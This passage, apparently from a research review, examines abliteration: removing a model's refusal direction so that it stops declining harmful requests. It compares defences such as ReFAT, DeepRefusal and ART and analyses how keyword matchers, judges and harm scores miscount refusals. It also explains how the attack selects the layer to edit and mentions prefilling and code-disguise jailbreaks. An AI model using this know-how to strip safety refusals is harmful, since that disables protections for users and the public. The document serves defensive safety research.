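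More openings gave gradients with a higher stable rank, but at the last layer the increase soon levelled off. Labunets attributes this to the model's predictions, which stay the same whatever opening the target has. (The model predicted "I" on all these prompts, so the gradients towards other words all share a component away from "I".) At layer 7, the stable rank was about 2.3 times as high as at the last layer. It ranged from about half to nearly double the stable rank of the targets, so the lemma predicts the trend much better than the values.

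In another experiment, Labunets varied the prompts used to attack the model. Labunets took nine subsets of 80 harmful prompts, all of which the model refuses, from a dataset that supplies a reply to each prompt. The subsets differed in how many kinds of opening these replies had, again from 1 to 16. For each subset, Labunets subtracted the average harmless activation from the activation of every harmful prompt. The mean of these differences is the usual refusal direction, and their stable rank indicates how well one direction can represent all of them.

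Subsets with more kinds of opening had a higher stable rank, and removing one direction increased harmful replies less on them and reduced refusals slightly less. But this experiment can't show that training on varied openings protects a model, because it used the same model throughout. Prompts whose replies begin in many ways may cover a wider range of requests, and one average direction would then fit each of them less well. The model's own refusals were also much less varied than the replies in the dataset.

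Only the last experiment changed the training and then attacked the resulting models. Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions that it normally answers, with the refusals split as evenly as possible among 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings. By the lemma, the targets had stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. The last two are lower than the number of openings because 40 refusals don't divide evenly among 12 or 16. Labunets attacked each copy at the earliest checkpoint where it refused at least 60% of the questions.

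Without this matching, the results would be hard to compare, because an attack can only remove refusals that a copy makes to begin with. Suppose copy A refuses 90% of the questions before the attack and 50% after it, while copy B goes from 30% to zero. B would look more robust because it lost 30 percentage points and A lost 40, even though B no longer refuses anything. Copies that learn different numbers of openings learn at different speeds, so training them all for the same number of steps could easily produce such a gap in starting rates. Starting every copy at about 60% gives the attack roughly the same amount to remove from each.

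At these matched checkpoints, copies trained on more openings had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals. Labunets also followed two copies through training. At its worst point, the copy trained on 8 openings lost 22 refusals on 40 questions (55 percentage points), while the copy trained on 16 lost 15 (37.5 points).

Training time may partly explain this. In both copies, the attack did the most damage around when the refusal rate first peaked, and less later. If copies with more openings needed more steps to reach 60%, the extra steps may have made them more resistant. The largest drops are useful here because they compare the two copies at their weakest, and the copy with 16 openings still did better. I would want to see this repeated over several training runs before relying on the size of the difference.

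### How far the result reaches

These results come from one model with a billion parameters, small sets of prompts, and English text. Labunets computed every loss on the first reply token alone, so the results leave out whatever the model learns from the rest of a refusal. The derivation covers supervised fine-tuning but not the reinforcement learning and preference training that often follow it.

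Labunets estimated each direction from the same prompts used to test the attack, which should make the attack stronger than it would be on new prompts. But the attack removed only one direction. If varied openings spread refusal over several directions, removing several might undo the benefit, and Labunets did not include such attacks. Labunets also considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

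Varied openings may also reduce refusals of harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on replies that refused and then gave reasons. They tested it on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. When the training replies opened with a formulaic refusal, the model answered 39% of the questions in one test set and 41% in another. When the opening refusals varied among 15 wordings, it answered 55% of both. Its compliance stayed at 2% on both sets of harmful requests.

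Even a friendly repeated opening made models answer fewer harmless questions. Models trained on the reasons alone answered 71% and 60% of them, but those trained with "Thank you for asking!" before every reason answered 44% and 46%. This shows that a repeated opening can change when a model refuses, even if the opening contains no refusal. Kim and Kim did not remove any directions, so their results do not show whether varied wording resists abliteration.

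### What this suggests about extended refusals

Extended refusals open with their topic. One example from Abu Shairah and colleagues begins "Email spoofing involves". The training data therefore probably had more varied first tokens than ordinary refusals do, and Labunets's account would predict a less concentrated refusal signal. This could partly explain why their models kept refusing after abliteration, but no experiment has isolated the effect of the openings.

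The openings may also be less varied than they look. Among the Llama-3.1-8B replies that Epifantsev and colleagues did not count as refusals, 31.2% began with "The" and 28.2% with "To". If neutral overviews begin in similar proportions, the stable rank of their first tokens is about 3.2, which is well above 1 but far below one direction per topic.

Another possible explanation has little to do with variety. A neutral overview can begin just like a helpful answer, so the first token no longer shows whether the model will refuse. Training on that token would do little to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the model might compute whether to refuse only later in its reply. A direction estimated just before the reply begins could miss that computation, even if refusal still depended on a single direction later in the reply.

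Two more training sets would help separate these explanations. One would contain short refusals with as many different first words as the extended ones, and the other extended refusals that all begin with the same word. If the short, varied refusals resisted the attack and the uniform extended ones did not, the openings would be the likely cause. The opposite result would point to the overview, the reasons, or the delay. Brugere and colleagues include OLMo-2 1B in their comparison of defences but do not test varied openings.

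## How refusals are counted when the refusal comes late

An extended refusal opens like an ordinary answer, so some common ways of counting refusals miss it. Anyone who reads all of the earlier reply about copying a parent's signature can tell that it is a refusal, but some methods score only the opening and others don't measure whether the model refused.

Researchers use five main methods.

- Keyword matching searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".
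- A first-token score adds up the probabilities that the model gives to typical refusal openings, such as "I", before it has written anything.
- A refusal judge is a language model that receives the request and the reply and answers whether the reply declines.
- A safety classifier labels the reply safe or unsafe, whether or not it is a refusal.
- A graded harm score, such as the one from the StrongREJECT benchmark, rates the reply from 0 to 1.

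The table lists the expected result of each method for three versions of the signature reply. These results are predicted from how the methods work, not measured.

| Method | Extended refusal | Same, with a usable tip in the overview | Overview only, no refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, first 150 characters | complied | complied | complied |
| Keywords, whole reply | refused | refused | complied |
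| First-token score | complied | complied | complied |
| Refusal judge | refused | refused | could go either way |
| Safety classifier | safe | possibly unsafe | safe |
| Graded harm score | near 0 | low, but above 0 | near 0 |

### Keywords and first tokens

Brugere and colleagues built a keyword matcher that searches the first 150 characters of a reply for 23 phrases. In the signature reply, "I'm sorry" begins about 20 characters past that limit. Real overviews can be longer. The first sentence of Abu Shairah and colleagues' sample reply on email spoofing has more than 190 characters, so the matcher would stop before the sentence ends.

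Searching more of the reply catches late refusals, but it can also count a model that complies as refusing, because the model may still add warnings and apologies. Young measured the effect on 42 models edited to remove refusal, searching replies of up to 512 tokens for 33 phrases. Keyword matching found refusals in 32.0% of replies when it covered the first 100 tokens, 36.0% with the first 256 tokens and 39.9% with the whole reply. WildGuard, a language model trained to label refusals and harmful content, found 31.5%. The excess came from replies that ran into the 512-token limit, where matching the whole reply gave a refusal rate 17.7 points above WildGuard's. Among shorter replies, it was 1.2 points below.

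At 100 tokens, the two rates matched almost perfectly when averaged across models, but for individual models they differed by an average of 7.0 points, in both directions.

Equal rates can also hide disagreement about which replies are refusals. Cohen's kappa measures agreement reply by reply and corrects it for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreements and p_e is the share that two unrelated labellers would reach by luck. On the edited models' 40,824 replies, whole-reply matching and WildGuard agreed 71.7% of the time. Given how often each reports a refusal, luck alone would produce 0.399 × 0.315 + 0.601 × 0.685 = 53.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.717 − 0.537)/(1 − 0.537) = 0.39. On the unedited models it was 0.73, and on all 74 models in the study 0.48. Keyword matching thus agreed least with the judge on edited models, which are the ones that matter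 in a test of abliteration.

Nobody labelled the replies in Young's study by hand, so these figures don't show which method was right. Young cites earlier results from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, in which language models trained as judges agreed best with human labels (kappa of about 0.81), followed by WildGuard (0.61) and keyword matching (0.37). However, nobody has checked WildGuard against human labels on replies from edited models.

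Young did not train any of the models on extended refusals. Doing so would add late refusals to the problem of late disclaimers. The training replies in the original test averaged 111 words, and 100 tokens is roughly 75 words. A search of the first 100 tokens would therefore probably reach most of the refusal sentences, but a search of the first 150 characters would miss most of them.

A first-token score is even less accurate. Suppose a model used to begin 95% of its refusals to some request with "I", but after extended-refusal training it begins only 2% of them that way, because it now starts with the topic. The score falls from 0.95 to 0.02 even if the model refuses every time. The score can also count compliance as refusal, since "I can help with that" begins with "I" too.

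### Judges and safety classifiers

Methods that judge the whole reply can count a refusal even when it comes late, but their results still differ. Abu Shairah and colleagues computed a refusal score, the percentage of replies judged safe, for each attacked extended-refusal model. They did this twice, once with Qwen2.5-14B and once with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

| Extended-refusal model, after the attack | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama Guard 3 | Difference |
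|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 92.7 | 90.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.9 | 94.6 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 96.7 | 89.3 | −7.4 |

The paper says that the two judges' scores differ by at most 4 points, which is wrong for the 1.5B model. On 550 questions, that model gave about 18 unsafe replies according to one judge and about 59 according to the other. The ranking of the three models also reverses between judges, so the paper can't support any claim about which resisted best. The broader result still holds, since every hardened model scores at least 89 with either judge. But the paper doesn't report Llama Guard scores for the original models after the attack, so the size of the benefit under that classifier is unknown.

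To check a refusal judge more closely, Brugere and colleagues compared it with their keyword matcher on two hardened versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using replies to 500 harmful prompts. One version used their own defence, INSEP, and the other used ART, a rival that trains the model to keep refusing after its refusal direction is removed. They report that the matcher and judge agreed on 88% of prompts for INSEP and 65% for ART, though the published counts give 64% for ART. They then read every reply on which the matcher and judge disagreed.

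| Finding on reading the reply | INSEP | ART |
|---|---|---|
| Judge wrong | 41 | 0 |
| Keyword matcher wrong | 12 | 173 |
| Ambiguous or broken reply | 1 | 7 |
| All disagreements | 54 | 180 |

With INSEP, the judge's usual mistake was to count compliance as refusal. When asked how to steal a neighbour's Christmas decorations, the model advised checking local laws and then gave instructions, and the judge labelled this a refusal. Of the 392 replies the judge labelled as refusals, 37 complied in this way and 3 leaked part of an answer, about a tenth in total.

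With ART, the matcher made nearly all the mistakes. In 163 cases the model gave an evasive answer, such as "I'm not sure what you're asking me to do", that contained none of the stock phrases. Whether these answers count as refusals is debatable, but none of the 163 conversations produced anything harmful when the researchers told the model to continue or repeated the request. In 159 of them, the model repeated its answer word for word.

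So which method is better depends on how a particular defence makes the model reply. The check would have missed any mistakes that the matcher and the judge both made, because the researchers assumed the two were right whenever they agreed.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared its judge's labels with human labels and found that the judge counted many refusals as compliance but few compliant replies as refusals. These errors would make a defence look weaker than it is, whereas those of the judge in the INSEP check would make it look stronger.

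Replies that mix refusal with other content are particularly hard to label. In *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), which concerns models that also accept images, a judge and a person labelled 100 replies. They agreed fairly well on whether a reply was a refusal (κ = 0.794) but poorly on whether it complied, refused directly or refused indirectly (κ = 0.438). In 29 of the replies, which declined and then offered an alternative, the person chose direct refusal and the judge chose indirect. This is mildly encouraging for extended refusals, since the extra content mostly caused disagreement about the type of refusal, not about whether there was one. But those replies refused first, and a long overview before the refusal might cause more confusion.

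Agreement between two judges is weak reassurance. In Young's study, WildGuard and a second judge, Qwen3Guard, agreed well on the edited models (κ = 0.82). Yet *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, found that Qwen3Guard and another recent judge, gpt-oss-safeguard, differed by about 30% in attack success rate on two of its models. Combining judges doesn't remove the problem either. A three-evaluator system in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) disagreed with human labels on 66 of 600 jailbreak attempts.

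To address this, Young suggests having people label a random sample of the replies on which the automatic methods disagree and a smaller sample of those on which they agree, which would take fairly little work. Labeling 100 disagreements would be enough to estimate an error rate near 10% to within about 6 percentage points either way. Labeling 50 agreements would help detect mistakes the methods share.

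### Partial help inside a refusal

A reply can refuse and still help, and even a perfect refusal judge would not measure that help. If the overview in the signature example included a practical tip about copying handwriting, the person asking would have the tip even if the next sentence refused. The reply would get the same yes-or-no refusal label as one without the tip. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried to keep such detail out of the training data, but a hardened model writes its own overviews, and an attack might change what it puts in them.

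Conversely, a reply can fail to refuse without being harmful. In Young's main comparison, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark was applied to the edited models' replies that WildGuard had not labelled as refusals. It rated 75.1% of them as harmful and the rest as not harmful.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, people sort replies into four classes: refusal, harmful compliance, non-harmful compliance and incoherent. An attempt at a harmful request counts as harmful compliance even if it helps only a little. A reply that keeps the frame of the request but leaves out its content counts as a refusal. Under these rules, a signature reply with a tip in it could be harmful compliance despite its apology, and a bland overview with no apology could be a refusal. This is close to what someone worried about misuse would want to know, but a keyword matcher counts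 refusals differently.

A graded harm score could in principle register a small leak without assigning the reply to a class. Brugere and colleagues use such a score, a version of StrongREJECT built on a small model, Gemma 2B. This model is separate from their refusal judge, so the judge's mistakes don't carry over into the harm results.

The accuracy of such scores depends on what they are used for. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared evaluators' yes-or-no verdicts with human labels. On one dataset, StrongREJECT matched the human labels 89.5% of the time, compared with 88.3% for HarmBench and 92.3% for the best evaluator. On a second dataset, which left out refusals and so contained more ambiguous replies, StrongREJECT matched them 93.0% of the time.

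*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) used a harder test, the average distance between an evaluator's score and a human score. StrongREJECT's error averaged 0.338 and ranged from 0.240 to 0.389, depending on which of three language models applied it. Asking the same models for a plain judgement gave errors between 0.165 and 0.191. Matching the first words of the reply had the largest error, 0.556.

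These results are compatible. If a person scores a reply 0.9 and an evaluator scores it 0.6, both scores count as compliance, but the evaluator's error is 0.3. Errors of that size would rarely hide the difference between a model that answers everything and one that refuses everything, but they could easily hide the difference between a clean extended refusal and one with a useful tip in its overview, which might be 0.1 or less. Neither study used the Gemma version, so its error may be larger or smaller.

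### How a poor count can weaken the attack

Many attacks try several edits and keep the one that seems to remove the most refusals. If refusals are miscounted during this selection, the attack may keep the wrong edit. This can do more damage than a miscount at the end of the experiment, which affects only the reported number.

Brugere and colleagues' attacks, for instance, choose a layer by adding two quantities and taking the lowest total. One is the share of 40 test prompts that the model still refuses, according to the 150-character matcher. The other is a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. Suppose two edits to an extended-refusal model have these invented values:

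| | Refusals that remain | Penalty | Total with a correct count | Total if the matcher misses every late refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 20% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Edit B | 95% | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

If refusals are counted correctly, the attack picks edit A, which removes most of them. If the matcher misses every refusal, only the penalty for changing the model affects the choice, so the attack picks edit B, which changes the model least. An accurate judge then finds that 95% of refusals survived. The defence looks excellent because the attack was poor, even though every number in the final table is correct.

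This is an inference, not an experimental result. Brugere and colleagues did not attack extended-refusal models. But their matcher found only 8 refusals in the 500 ART replies, so the refusal part of the total may have had little effect on the choice of layer against that model. It is unknown whether a better count would have led to a stronger attack.

Young's results show that choices based on keyword counts can go wrong. The editing tool in that study picked its edits by keyword counts on a development set. The method that looked best on those prompts was also the best on new prompts, as judged by WildGuard, in only 7 of 12 comparisons. Some of the misses were probably due to the change of prompts rather than the keywords.

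The original test of extended refusals largely avoids this problem. Abu Shairah and colleagues chose each direction by the measured drop in refusal, so a change in the opening words alone should not have misled them. But they probably measured that drop with the same safe-or-unsafe label that they report. If so, a direction that deleted the refusal sentence and left a harmless overview would have looked like a failed attack. Anyone who repeats the test with a tool that counts keywords in the opening could make the same model look more resistant to abliteration.

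## Training a model to refuse while its refusal direction is removed

Plain and extended refusal training do not use the refusal direction. A more direct approach is to estimate the direction and train the model to refuse with that direction removed. To refuse without it, the model has to rely on something else.

Training a model with its refusal direction removed can teach it something that ordinary refusal training can't. Training reduces the loss −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the reply it should learn. Suppose a chat model begins a refusal with probability 0.9 normally, and 0.1 once its refusal direction is removed. Ordinary refusal training starts from a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.11, which leaves little to learn. With the direction removed, the loss starts at −ln 0.1 = 2.30, and training targets the condition that an attacker will create.

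In an experiment that isolates this effect, Russinovich (*Fool's Gold*, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B to write a harmless marker string in reply to certain prompts. When a simulated abliteration was active during training, the model wrote the marker in 0.55% of replies before a real attack and 99.98% after it. When the training used the unmodified model, the figures were 78.31% and 0.14%. Other loss terms kept the unattacked model close to its original behaviour, which probably widened the difference. Still, a behaviour that a model learns in its unmodified state can disappear almost completely when someone edits the model.

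### ReFAT step by step

Yu and colleagues call their method refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). Adversarial training exposes a model to the disturbances it will have to withstand. Finding the most damaging disturbance usually takes a computationally intensive search, which ReFAT replaces by removing the refusal direction.

The researchers chose this substitute after studying jailbreak prompts from four attack methods. In three models, successful jailbreaks moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. They also argue that removing the direction approximates the worst possible disturbance, but they compared it with only 99 random directions. This is weak evidence, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is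 nearly at right angles to any direction that matters.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmless requests paired with helpful answers.
2. Every fourth time, estimate the refusal direction again at each layer, as the difference in means between 32 harmful and 32 harmless training requests.
3. With probability 0.5, remove these directions from the activations of the harmful requests, in roughly the last three quarters of the layers.
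4. Update the weights to make the refusals and the helpful answers more likely.

Training re-estimates the refusal direction repeatedly because the weights keep changing. If it always removed the original direction, the refusal signal could shift to a new direction and stay just as concentrated. Re-estimating accounts for this shift, at least while the signal can still be found from the difference in means.

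Removing the direction only half the time also trains the model to refuse with the direction intact, as it will be for most users. The researchers tried removal probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and found that 0.5 best balanced safety with and without an attack.

The harmless examples keep the model from learning to refuse everything. The training set has 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones, and 150 from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. But ReFAT never removes the refusal direction from harmless requests, so the model could learn to treat its absence as a sign of harm. After a real abliteration, which affects every prompt, such a model might refuse harmless requests too. The researchers measured over-refusal only in models that had not been attacked.

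### Results for ReFAT

The test used 400 harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three safety classifiers. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, after direction ablation.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.3 | 85.6 | 92.8 |
| Plain refusal training | 50.8 | 70.0 | 44.2 |
| R2D2 | 43.9 | 44.6 | – |
| CAT | 36.5 | 67.2 | 64.4 |
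| LAT | 45.0 | – | – |
| ReFAT | 10.4 | 21.1 | 18.8 |

R2D2, CAT and LAT are other forms of adversarial training. R2D2 trains on jailbreak prompts optimised by search, CAT perturbs the input token embeddings, and LAT perturbs the residual stream. None specifically removes the refusal direction, and none resisted this attack nearly as well as ReFAT.

Young cites the fall from 53% to 10% on Llama-3-8B, which matches the original result. The hardened Llama already scored 7.6% without an attack, so ablation added less than 3 points, compared with about 15 on Mistral and 14 on Gemma.

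In the sample replies, the attacked model often starts in a friendly tone and then declines. Asked how to steal someone's identity, it opens with a quip and refuses in the next sentence. Removing the refusal direction still changed how these replies began, but it no longer prevented the refusal.

By the researchers' count, CAT and LAT need about 10 times as much computation as ReFAT, and R2D2 needs about 1,700 times as much. ReFAT lowered MMLU scores by at most 0.7 points. On 100 XSTest questions kept out of training, compliance barely changed for Llama and Gemma and fell from 92.4% to 88.4% for Mistral. These questions resemble the 150 in the training set, so they may be an easy test. In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein, 2026), a later version of ReFAT led to refusals of more than 20% of harmless prompts.

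### DeepRefusal

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed DeepRefusal, which makes the removal less predictable. It uses one direction for the whole network, chosen before training by Arditi and colleagues' method and then fixed. During training, each layer has a 50% chance of being selected, and each token within a selected layer has a 50% chance of losing its component along the direction, so a given token at a given layer is affected a quarter of the time. Refusal therefore can't depend on the signal from any one layer or any one point in the reply.

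DeepRefusal also removes the refusal direction on harmless examples, so the model can't use its absence to tell whether a request is harmful. In some training examples, the model must also refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, a technique borrowed from Qi and colleagues.

Xie and colleagues tested four models against direction ablation, pre-written jailbreak prompts, optimised prompts, requests disguised as code, and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the reply. They ran direction ablation twice, once with the direction from the original model and once with a direction estimated on the hardened model. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

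| Model | Original model | DeepRefusal, original's direction | DeepRefusal, its own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.4 | 0.0 | 36.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.8 | 0.0 | – |

For Mistral, the direction came from a copy with extra refusal training.

The abstract reports that attack success fell by about 95%, a figure Young repeats when discussing defences against direction ablation. But this figure averages over all the attacks, and their results varied widely. When the attack ablated the hardened model's own direction, success fell by over 99% on Llama-3 and Gemma but by only 59% on Llama-2. On Mistral, disguising requests as code still worked 73.5% of the time, down from 86.5%. Across all 23 combinations of model and attack in the main results, average success fell from 63.3% to 5.7%, a cut of 91%.

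The best evidence that the removal itself matters comes from varying its probability during training on Llama-3-8B. At a probability of zero, the method reduces to refusal training with harmful openings, and ablation succeeded 77.7% of the time. Ablation still succeeded 73.5% of the time at 0.3, but only 3.3% at 0.5. Xie and colleagues don't explain why their main results give 0.2% for the same setting. Over-refusal rose with the removal probability, from 20% at zero to 28.5% at 0.5 and 49.5% at 1.

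Xie and colleagues also tried re-estimating the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does, and ablation then succeeded 75.8% of the time. They found the new estimates too unstable to control refusal reliably, which is hard to reconcile with ReFAT's success on the same base model. Prefilling also succeeded against this variant 76.2% of the time, although training on harmful openings alone reduced that rate to 3.0%. Something else may have gone wrong in that run, so it is weak evidence against repeated estimates.

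### ART

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the permanent weight edit during training. ART estimates a refusal direction at every layer, tries editing each layer's weights in turn, and keeps the edit that makes harmful answers most likely. It then computes an update that makes those answers less likely in the edited model and applies it to the unedited weights. A second loss term preserves the unedited model's safe replies.

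This procedure trains the edited model only to make the harmful answer unlikely, so an evasive or confused reply satisfies the training objective as well as a refusal does. This may explain the evasive replies that Brugere and colleagues got when they tested ART.

ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93 to 49% on Gemma 3 1B and from 99 to 65% on Llama-3.1-8B. Kuo and colleagues used a scoring rule that was much harsher on the defense than those used for ReFAT and DeepRefusal, whose results look far better. They edited each layer separately at three strengths, which gives 96 versions of the larger model, and counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if any version complied. If each version had an independent 1% chance of complying, the attacker would succeed on 1 − 0.99⁹⁶ = 62% of prompts. Real edits are not independent, but the example shows how much the scoring rule can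 raise the measured success rate.

Even the two papers that tested Llama-3-8B report different baselines. Direction ablation succeeded on the original model 53.3% of the time in Yu and colleagues' test and 92.5% in Xie and colleagues'. With LAT, the rates were 45.0% and 91.0%, respectively. The three defences therefore can't be ranked by their scores.

ART raised Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 11%. Kuo and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which would miss evasive replies, so the true rate may be higher. They compared ART with five defences against harmful fine-tuning but with no other defence against abliteration.

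### Testing with the attack used in training

All three methods train the model against a refusal direction computed as a difference in means, and their tests mainly remove a direction computed the same way. A low score in such a test shows that the training worked, but not whether refusal survives a different estimate of the direction. Brugere and colleagues make this objection, noting that an attacker can estimate the direction from other prompts, at another layer, or at another token position.

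How serious this is depends on how far the estimates differ. If two directions have cosine similarity c, removing one leaves √(1 − c²) of the length of the other. *AnchorRep* (2026) estimated the refusal direction of Llama-3-8B repeatedly with one recipe, and the estimates had an average similarity of 0.995, which leaves 10%. When the number or wording of the prompts and templates was changed one at a time, similarity to the standard estimate stayed at 0.94 or above, which leaves at most 34%. Joad and colleagues found directions for different kinds of refusal that had similarities of around 0.5, which leaves 87%. Repeating the same recipe on an unchanged model therefore repeats almost the same test, but using different contrast prompts can remove something that training did not cover.

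After DeepRefusal training on Llama-2, ablating the direction used in training no longer worked at all, but ablating a direction estimated on the hardened model succeeded on more than a third of requests. Circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the activations leading to harmful output, showed the opposite pattern on Llama-3-8B. Xie and colleagues found that ablation succeeded 48.0% of the time with the direction from the original model, but only 1.2% of the time with one estimated on the defended model. A new estimate isn't always a stronger attack, so a careful tester would try both.

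Yu and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that ReFAT also helps against attacks that weren't used in training. It lowered the success rate of all four kinds of jailbreak prompt on all three models, from an average of 40.7% to 11.8%, compared with 28.2% for plain refusal training. This is useful protection, and it rules out the idea that the model learned only to recognise an edit. But according to the researchers, these jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction. If so, they attack the same direction by another method, and the results provide little evidence about a different one. The researchers also suspect that their harmless contrast prompts were too narrow, and recommend more varied ones.

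The evidence that DeepRefusal's protection transfers to attacks outside its training is mixed. When Llama-3-8B was trained with DeepRefusal but without the harmful openings, it still resisted direction ablation completely, and requests disguised as code succeeded only 5.2% of the time. But prefilling succeeded 83.7% of the time and optimised prompts 50%. Much of the protection against those two attacks came from training on harmful openings, so the full method's low prefilling score measures resistance to an attack used in training.

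Xie and colleagues reply more directly in their appendix, where they attacked Llama-3-8B with three directions found by other means. One came from a classifier that separates harmful from harmless activations, and two from Wollschläger and colleagues' work on multiple refusal directions. The attacks succeeded 66.9%, 90.6% and 46.8% of the time against the original model, and 1.3%, 0.0% and 0.0% of the time against DeepRefusal. Brugere and colleagues overlook these tests when they write that each earlier defence faced at most one attack from the abliteration family.

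However, the appendix covers only one model, and the ordinary attack had already failed on it. Llama-2 would have been a harder case. Xie and colleagues also don't state whether they computed these three directions on the hardened model or the original, and an attacker would compute them on the hardened one.

ART's results are similar. It reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks on Gemma from 20% to 5%, although it never trains on prefilled replies. But harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded about as often with ART (76.8%) as without it (76.6%). Conversely, Kuo and colleagues found that defences built to survive harmful fine-tuning often fail against simpler tampering. Adding ART to one of those defences, TAR, reduced the success rate of harmful fine-tuning to 43% and of abliteration to 67%, so the two kinds of training can complement each other.

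## Plain refusal training as a control

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART each add a new component to ordinary safety training. If the resulting model still refuses after abliteration, that component may be the cause. But the model has also seen extra harmful prompts, its replies may have changed in length, and it may now refuse too readily or answer badly. Comparing it with the original model can't separate these explanations, because the two may differ in all these ways.

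A control model gets the same training as the defended model, minus the component being tested. Suppose that after an attack, a model with no added training refuses 10% of harmful requests and the defended model refuses 80%. If the control refuses 70%, most of the gain comes from ordinary training, but if it refuses 15%, most of the gain comes from the new component.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two safety-training methods in a matched pair of models and an unmatched pair. The matched models have the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training. The unmatched models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differ in architecture, data and general capability, so any of these could explain a difference between them.

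For abliteration, each rival explanation needs its own check.

| Possible reason for refusal after the attack | What would test it |
|---|---|
| More safety training of any kind | Simple refusal hardening with the same prompts, settings and number of training steps |
| Longer or more detailed replies | Extended-refusal training on the same prompts |
| A training term that keeps the model close to the original | A model trained with that term but without the new ingredient |
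| Refusing too readily | The refusal rate on harmless prompts, before and after the attack |
| Damage to the model | Coherence, exam scores and the quality of ordinary answers |

Simple refusal hardening is the basic control for any defence that fine-tunes a model on refusals. Extended-refusal training is a more demanding control. It changes only the text of the replies, so a defence that acts on the refusal direction should outperform it to justify the added complexity. When extended-refusal training is the defence being tested, the control is training on short refusals to the same prompts.

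Comparison with a control model can't rule out over-refusal or damage, because the control may have the same fault. Both need to be measured directly, with more than one test. *Decoy Direction Optimization* reports that a version of Yi-1.5-9B trained with LAT never complied with a harmful request after direction ablation. Its MMLU score was 71.3, the same as the original's, but in the paper's over-refusal test it answered only 0.4% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 98% for the original.

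### Few papers include a plain control

Most papers on defences against abliteration compare a new method with other published ones. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, cites extended-refusal training but tests four other defences. *Decoy Direction Optimization* uses six trained defences, none of them plain refusal training. These comparisons help a developer choose a method, but they don't explain why it works.

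The methods in both papers edit weights without fine-tuning the model, so plain refusal training would not be an exact control for them. A random edit of the same kind would be closer, and *Decoy Direction Optimization* includes one. ART does fine-tune the model, and removing the loss term that simulates abliteration would give something close to a plain control, but Kuo and colleagues do not include this in their comparisons.

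*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compares LAT with supervised safety fine-tuning. It attacks each model with refusal directions taken from both models, using 520 harmful requests. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have used extended-refusal training as a control for another defence.

Xie and colleagues ran the clearest test of a plain control on larger models. They trained copies on DeepRefusal's training data, which includes 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 harmless ones and 500 meant to reduce over-refusal. One copy had ordinary refusal training, and another was also trained to refuse after a harmful opening. The table gives the attack success rates (%) when the direction removed was estimated on the model itself.

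| Model | Original | Plain refusal training | Plain training with harmful openings | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.5 | 83.5 | 77.7 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.4 | 73.3 | 80.6 | 36.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.9 | 77.5 | 77.4 | 0.0 |

The copy with harmful openings is the closer control, since DeepRefusal uses them too. More safety training explains little of DeepRefusal's advantage here. Over-refusal doesn't explain it either, at least on Llama-3, where the plain copy refused 39.5% of harmless prompts before the attack and DeepRefusal refused 28.5%. The plain copy still complied with most harmful requests after the attack.

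The control's results depend heavily on which direction the attack removes. On Llama-2 with plain refusal training, the attack succeeded 20.7% of the time when it removed the direction estimated on the original model, and 73.3% of the time when it removed the direction estimated on the trained copy. A tester who tried only the original model's direction would have concluded that plain refusal training was a good defence.

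A control also helps to show which part of a method causes its side effects. DeepRefusal lowered Llama-3's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 75.4 to 72.4, but plain refusal training lowered it further, to 70.5. The loss therefore seems to come from the training the two methods share, and removing the refusal direction during training may not have added to it. On Llama-2, plain refusal training also raised the success rate of prefilling from 30.1% to 64.5%.

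Other papers report very different results for the same kind of control. In Yu and colleagues' tests of ReFAT, plain refusal training more than halved attack success on Gemma-7B, but in Xie and colleagues' tests it made almost no difference. The training data and the judges differed. Each test of a defence therefore needs its own control, because a figure from another paper could be far too high or too low.

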